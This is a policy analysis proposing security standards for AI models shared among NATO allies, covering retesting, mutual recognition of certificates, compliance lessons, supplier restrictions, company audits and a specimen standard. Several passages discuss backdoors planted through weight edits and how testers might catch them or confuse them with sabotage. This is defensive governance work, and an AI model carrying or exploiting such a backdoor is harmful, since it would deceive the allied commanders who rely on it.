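| Any change to the weights or an add-on | All tests for that version, and a comparison with the previous one |
| New standing instructions, filters or tools | Tests with hostile inputs, in the software that staff use |
| New server software | File checks, attestation and a sample of the behaviour tests |
| Move to another data centre | Inspection of the site, but not of the model |
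| Publication of a new attack | A test against that attack within an agreed number of days |
| Use for a more dangerous task | The tests for the stricter grade |

### Accepting another nation's certificate

The Common Criteria are the closest precedent for mutual recognition. They are international rules for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, and about 30 countries have agreed to recognise certificates issued under them. Licensed laboratories do the testing, national bodies issue the certificates, and members periodically assess each other's certification bodies. Some members accept certificates without issuing any, which would suit smaller allies.

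Since 2014, recognition among all members of the Common Criteria arrangement has covered only fairly basic evaluations and those based on requirements that members developed together, though some European countries recognise stricter evaluations among themselves. Members may also decline to recognise a certificate if the product will protect classified information. Allied planning models fall into that category, so NATO could copy the arrangement's procedures, but its members would need their own agreement to recognise each other's certificates.

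Products also change more slowly than models. Under the Common Criteria, a developer can keep a product's certificate without a full evaluation by explaining why a change is minor. That is reasonable for a new menu in a firewall, but it would be unsafe for changes to a model's weights, because a small edit can plant a backdoor.

Recognising each other's test results saves allies a lot of work. If twelve nations each tested the same five models, they would carry out 60 evaluations, but they would need only five if they all accepted one result per model. The Pentagon official who described the toolkit made a similar point at a conference, saying that for a model certified under an aligned process, "we may not have to run it through our process", Breaking Defense reported.

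Sharing one laboratory's results saves work, but it also means that every nation misses whatever that laboratory misses. Suppose the laboratory has a 60% chance of finding a certain kind of backdoor. If all twelve nations rely on it, there is a 40% chance that they all miss the backdoor. A second laboratory with the same detection rate would lower this to 16% if its mistakes were independent of the first's, and testing each model twice would still take only ten evaluations. One laboratory's result should be enough for a model that formats reports, but a model that helps choose river crossings needs results from two.

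### What US compliance rules teach

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares US rules that make organisations protect dangerous facilities or sensitive data. It counts seven regimes, although its overview lists eight. The regimes need a capable leader, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Weakness in any one of these tends to leave gaps in security.

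| Regime | What went wrong | What allies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Electric grid | Some companies did not fully follow voluntary rules, and Congress added penalties in 2005 | Make access to shared models depend on compliance |
| Cloud services for government | Slow approvals led some agencies to use uncertified services | Give laboratories deadlines and enough staff to meet them |
| Health records | Investigative staff fell by 30% from 2010 to 2023 while incidents rose | Tie inspectors' funding to the number of models |
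| Payment cards | Some scanners missed known flaws, so insecure companies received certificates | Test laboratories with planted backdoors |
| Chemical plants | Officials left cybersecurity guidance unrevised for over a decade | Put an expiry date on every technical annex |

The electricity grid is the best comparison for a coalition, because one careless utility can endanger the others. But the federal government could fine electricity companies, and NATO's members have no such authority above them. Their strongest practical sanction is to disconnect a nation from the shared model, which also hurts the operation it is supporting. A graduated response would be more credible, starting with a deadline for repairs and then limiting the nation to low-risk tasks.

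Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regime produces the best security, because little data on security performance is public. Their findings are therefore better evidence about how to get organisations to comply than about how much compliance improves their security.

### Who gets the strongest models

The United States has good reasons to be selective about which allies receive its best models. It cannot recall weights once an enemy has copied them, and one careless holder can undo everyone else's precautions. A model that finds unknown software flaws would also help an enemy attack American systems. The United States may also want to keep a commercial lead and some political influence.

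Allies reply that they face the same attackers and need equally good tools to find their own flaws before those attackers do. Combined headquarters also work badly if American officers can use a model that their allied colleagues cannot. Some Europeans go further and want models that no foreign government can withdraw. France's Arcadia system and the Dutch parliament's call for an alternative to Palantir reflect that concern.

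Sovereignty has drawbacks, because a national model may be weaker and each additional one needs its own tests and guards. But if every ally uses a single American supplier, their models will share the same flaws and they will all depend on that supplier. NATO's digital strategy supports parts of both arguments. It calls for reusing or buying existing products before creating new ones, but also for reducing dependence on particular vendors.

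A standard cannot oblige the United States to supply a model, but it could make refusals less arbitrary. Any nation whose data centre met a published security level would be eligible to host the model, and a supplier nation that still refused would have to explain why in confidence. Nations below that level would connect to a model hosted elsewhere. An ally that wants full independence would still have to fund its own model.

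### Suppliers' limits on military use

Companies can also restrict what allies do with their models. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its model for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

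The Pentagon argues that elected governments should decide how their forces fight, and that a commander cannot depend on software whose maker may object halfway through an operation. The company argues that it understands its model's failures better than a customer does, and that a lawful use can still be reckless. Both arguments have merit. The memorandum NSPM-11, which bars companies from making unapproved changes, strengthens the Pentagon's position but contains no commitment to B.

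A security standard should require suppliers to declare every restriction before delivery, including behaviour trained into the model. Otherwise, testers who find that a model gives vaguer answers about one type of weapon could not tell whether the cause was company policy or sabotage. The standard does not have to settle which uses are right. Contracts should also require notice before a new restriction takes effect. Ninety days would be a reasonable start, since B may need that long to test and accredit a replacement.

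### Binding rules and speed

NATO wants to adopt new technology within 24 months, and an official told UK Defence Journal that this can be too slow. NATO's review board must avoid unnecessary barriers to adopting AI. Opponents of binding rules argue that a detailed text would soon require outdated tests. Nguyen listed the gap between fast-moving technology and slower rules among NATO's main challenges.

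The argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones fail with the least careful holders, where they matter most. The experience of American grid operators supports this. A nation that skips tests also gets its model sooner, which gives careful allies an incentive to skip them too.

Allies can reduce the conflict by separating lasting rules from details that change. A duty to verify signatures should still make sense in ten years, but a list of hostile inputs may be out of date in three months. Under NATO's procedure, the responsible committee can approve minor amendments itself, but changes that significantly affect users need a new ratification, and a tougher test might count as one of these. The binding text should therefore name the technical body that updates the test set and require models to pass the current version. Governments would give up their veto over individual tests. In return,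 an ally that rejected an update could keep using the model nationally, but not on the shared network.

### Can allies rely on the company audits?

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That deadline is for hiring, so allies should not expect findings by then. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

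These promises implement the accord that technology executives signed with President Trump in September. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 companies in November 2024 whether they would keep their earlier pledges under a new president, and only some said they would.

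The controls are meant to stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. That is useful after the Medicare breach, but B also needs to know whether weights have been stolen or a model contains a hidden backdoor, and the published terms don't require auditors to check for either. The audits do not cover B's data centre or its fine-tuned version, and Mistral, whose models NATO can use in Maven, is not among the six.

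Allies should accept the audits only as supporting evidence. A purchase contract could require the company to show buyers the audit's scope, methods and unresolved findings, and to undergo a separate security examination by cleared staff. If a company refused to show the findings, its audit should not count towards a certificate.

### A specimen standard

The outline below combines the measures discussed so far. No government or NATO body has drafted or endorsed it, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

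**Minimum rules for every shared model**

1. Each nation that supplies or changes a model signs a complete list of its files, and the host checks the list at every start.
2. Hosts refuse file formats that can run code when opened.
3. A bill of materials in one agreed format travels inside the signed list.
4. Servers load only versions in the allied register, and check every few minutes whether anyone has withdrawn them.
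5. Fine-tuned weights take the highest classification and all the release restrictions of their training documents.
6. Retrieved passages and answers carry labels for both secrecy and trust.
7. Nations report a suspected compromise within 24 hours, and duty desks acknowledge warnings within one hour.
8. Commanders name a fallback for every task that uses the model.
9. Suppliers declare restrictions on use and give 90 days' notice of new ones.

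**Stricter grades.** Each model receives separate grades for secrecy and integrity.

| Grade | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Ordinary access controls | One laboratory's tests, with logs in use |
| High | RAND's SL3, limits on queries and shared descriptions of copying attempts | The basic tests, plus substitution tests and a second model for important answers |
| Highest | SL4, hardware limits on outgoing data and few hosts, moving to SL5 when hosts can achieve it | Two unrelated laboratories, at least three unrelated models for critical facts, and an officer's approval |

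The host keeps the signed files, bill of materials, test results, inspection reports and incident records as evidence. Every user nation can see the public part of the certificate. An ally with cleared inspectors can request the rest, except information that another nation has forbidden the host to share.

**Review dates**

| Item | Review |
|---|---|
| Hostile-input tests | Every three months |
| Algorithms and file formats | Every year, and immediately after a serious break |
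| Model certificates | Every year, or after any change that requires a retest |
| Hosts' protection against theft | Every year, with unannounced visits at the highest grade |
| National reservations | Every year |
| The standard itself | Every two years |

Hosts would have 12 months to bring models already in service up to the minimum rules, and a further year to meet the stricter grades. During that further year, they could use a model only for tasks at the grade it had already reached.
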